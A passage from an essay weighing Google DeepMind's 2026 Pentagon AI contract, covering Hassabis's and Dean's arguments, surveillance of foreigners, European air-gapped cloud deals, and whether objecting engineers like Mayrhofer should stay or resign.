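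Even Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and the executive who spoke out most openly, argued partly from American law. In a February post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that limits searches, but US courts do not apply the amendment to searches of foreigners' property abroad. He added that surveillance systems are prone to political misuse, which is as much a danger in Europe as in the United States.

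Google could defend foreign surveillance directly by pointing out that European states also spy abroad and that Anthropic, the strictest of the American companies, supports lawful foreign intelligence work. This defense would at least address Mayrhofer's objection, but Google would have to tell its European customers and staff that it accepts the use of its AI on foreigners' communications.

### Demis Hassabis on democratic governments

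Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August, made the moral case for military work more fully than Walker. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he argued that Western democratic values were under threat and that his company was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely suited to do so. He was more specific two months later in Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025). He said capable models were now available to everyone, including hostile states, so DeepMind should concentrate on cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it was the best in the world. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

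This is a strong argument for defensive work. An engineer who finds security flaws in hospital software before a hostile state does may save lives, and a scientist who refuses all government contracts gives up that chance. In January 2026 Hassabis repeated at a staff meeting that it made sense to support elected governments in cyber defence and biosecurity, according to a Business Insider report relayed by TechSpot. The April contract, however, does not limit the Pentagon to those two fields.

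Hassabis also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying that Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner, the researcher who resigned over the deal, replies that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner also writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that, by Hassabis's account, the agreement to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014 ruled out using its technology for "military or intelligence purposes". A ban on intelligence work would have protected Mayrhofer, whatever his nationality, from the use he fears, at least where DeepMind's technology was involved.

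Turner's main reply is that even if Hassabis is right that democracies must adopt advanced AI to keep ahead of China, a company can supply it for some uses and refuse others. The contract terms Turner drafted would have allowed missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people.

One objection is that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms. According to Turner, a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use". He concedes the objection but answers that Google could then have walked away, and that refusals by two large companies would have encouraged others to resist, which nobody can test now. OpenAI's revised contract suggests there was some room for firmer wording, though probably not for a ban on profiling foreigners, which no company is known to have obtained.

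The US government makes a different argument. It told Anthropic that a start-up has no right to dictate national policy. American voters can remove a president but not Google's chief executive, and nobody elects a company to choose which lawful operations an army may carry out. For Americans, this is a good reason to set the limits in law. Axios noted that without new laws, contracts with the Pentagon may remain open to loopholes.

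Mayrhofer cannot vote in American elections, and Congress has shown little interest in protecting foreigners abroad. Hassabis's appeal to "democratically elected governments" does not address this problem, because an elected government answers to its own citizens and may treat foreigners badly without losing votes.

### The drone-swarm contest

Google can point to one military project that it abandoned, apparently because of its own ethics review. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice, turning spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions. On 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was withdrawing, citing a lack of "resourcing". Records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified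 AI deal* and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The Next Web's headline wrongly dates the withdrawal to the day of the deal, almost 11 weeks later, when the news came out.

The episode supports what managers had told staff. At the January meeting, Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, described a "robust process" for judging defence work by whether its benefits "substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, a minor site that also relied on Business Insider. Turner, too, welcomed the withdrawal as a sign that the review sometimes has an effect. The Pentagon still signed with Google in April, so declining one project had not ruined the relationship. But Google had given a practical reason for declining, so the case does not show how the Pentagon would have reacted to an open refusal on ethical grounds.

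Reviewers could judge the contest because they knew what the product was for. The April deal, by contrast, included access through an API, Google told Bloomberg, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. On an air-gapped network, an officer could use Gemini to convert spoken orders into commands for a machine, the same idea that was rejected before, or an analyst could feed it a batch of e-mails from Austria, and no one at Google would know. Google could weigh the general risks before it signed, but it cannot review these uses one by one.

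The Pentagon itself might tell Google about some uses if their classified agreement provides for a two-way exchange of information, as Google's 2025 contract does. Biddle (2026) found such a provision in the contracts that all four AI companies signed that year, after The Intercept sued for them, and reported it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The government had not released Google's classified papers by September. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, read the 2025 contracts as evidence that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. On her reading, more information would make Google a closer partner but not necessarily a better check on the department.

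### American protection and European contracts

Supporters can also argue that Europeans benefit from American military strength. Tens of thousands of US troops are stationed in Europe, and most EU countries rely on NATO for their defence. Austria is neutral and not a member, but most of its neighbours are. On this argument, Austrians would also be less safe if the US military fell behind its rivals in AI.

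The argument extends to surveillance. In August 2024 Austrian police arrested suspects in a plot to attack Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, and the CIA's deputy director later said that CIA information had helped them. American intelligence had probably protected thousands of people in Mayrhofer's country. The case is good evidence for sharing intelligence about particular suspects, but much weaker evidence for monitoring EU citizens in bulk, and it doesn't show whether the US government would leave its critics alone.

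European armed forces have meanwhile become Google's customers:

- **Germany:** In 2025 BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, ordered two physically separate Google cloud installations for its own data centres, to be ready by the end of 2027.
- **Britain:** In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded Google a cloud contract worth £400 million.
- **NATO:** In November 2025 the alliance's communications agency bought Google cloud and AI services for its analysis and training centre in Poland.

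All three use an air-gapped version of Google's cloud. The customer keeps the machines on premises it controls, and the management software runs there too, with no connection to Google or the public internet. Staff bring in updates separately. If the system works as designed, Google cannot read the customer's files, and a US court order to Google would produce nothing because the company does not hold them.

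These contracts weaken the broadest version of Mayrhofer's worry, that Google's AI as such is a danger to Europeans, because defence officials with demanding security standards think they can use it safely. But the air gap protects any customer's secrets from the supplier, so it keeps German military files from Google and also keeps Google from seeing what the Pentagon does with Europeans' messages. The system in a German army data centre does not protect a professor in Linz, because his messages are not stored on it.

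The contracts also make Europe dependent on an American company for security updates, spare parts and newer models. An isolated cloud keeps running if relations with Washington break down, but the US government could restrict these supplies. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft e-mail account after US sanctions, though Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. European officials took the report as a warning about their suppliers. The Next Web notes that European defence companies such as Helsing, a German maker of military AI, are developing their own systems for specific tasks. That could reduce the dependence, but it would not stop US agencies from analysing data they already hold.

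Mayrhofer is not known to have commented on the European contracts, but he might accept some of that work because he made an exception for strictly defensive action. Defenders of the Pentagon deal who cite NATO's purchases still have to explain why a contract that protects European military data should reassure European civilians.

### Staying, refusing or leaving

A European who works for both a university and Google could respond to the deal by staying and trying to influence the company. Hassabis's career is the best-known test of that approach. He told his biographer that he had once wanted safeguards that did not depend on trust, but later worked on building trust and gaining a seat "at the table". Turner replies that this seat produced no binding limits in the April contract. He infers this from the reported terms and admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

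Dean sought influence more publicly, signing a legal brief in March that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the signatures of Google staff added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Google still signed the deal about six weeks later. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that in August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, and Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest. A part-time engineer in Austria could hardly expect more influence over military contracts than Dean and Hassabis had.

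Such an engineer can still greatly influence a product. Mayrhofer's team made encryption standard on cheap phones, which has protected far more Europeans than any known protest against the deal has. This is the best argument for staying, and it is strongest for people who work on security or privacy.

Refusing particular work has a mixed record. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build the air-gap technology the company needed for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. Google later built such a system and now sells it to NATO. Open protest has since become riskier. Google fired more than two dozen employees after demonstrations in 2024 against its contract with Israel, according to Transformer.

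How much a refusal matters also depends on the job. Mayrhofer could easily avoid working on the Pentagon's AI because he worked on phones, but for the same reason his refusal would not have deprived the Pentagon of anything. In contrast, a researcher who improves Gemini's German may help both a student in Graz and an intelligence analyst in Maryland, and cannot withhold the improvement from only one of them.

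Leaving has not changed the contract either, though the resignations kept it in the news six months later, when the BBC reported on the staff backlash, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Resignations helped end Project Maven, but that was a much smaller contract. An engineer who leaves also loses any say over the products that friends and students use.

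Staying is therefore the better choice for an engineer who mainly wants to protect those users, as long as Google still lets its engineers build protections that Google itself cannot break. But Mayrhofer mainly wanted to stop working for a company that he expected to help the US government monitor him and his family, so he had to leave.
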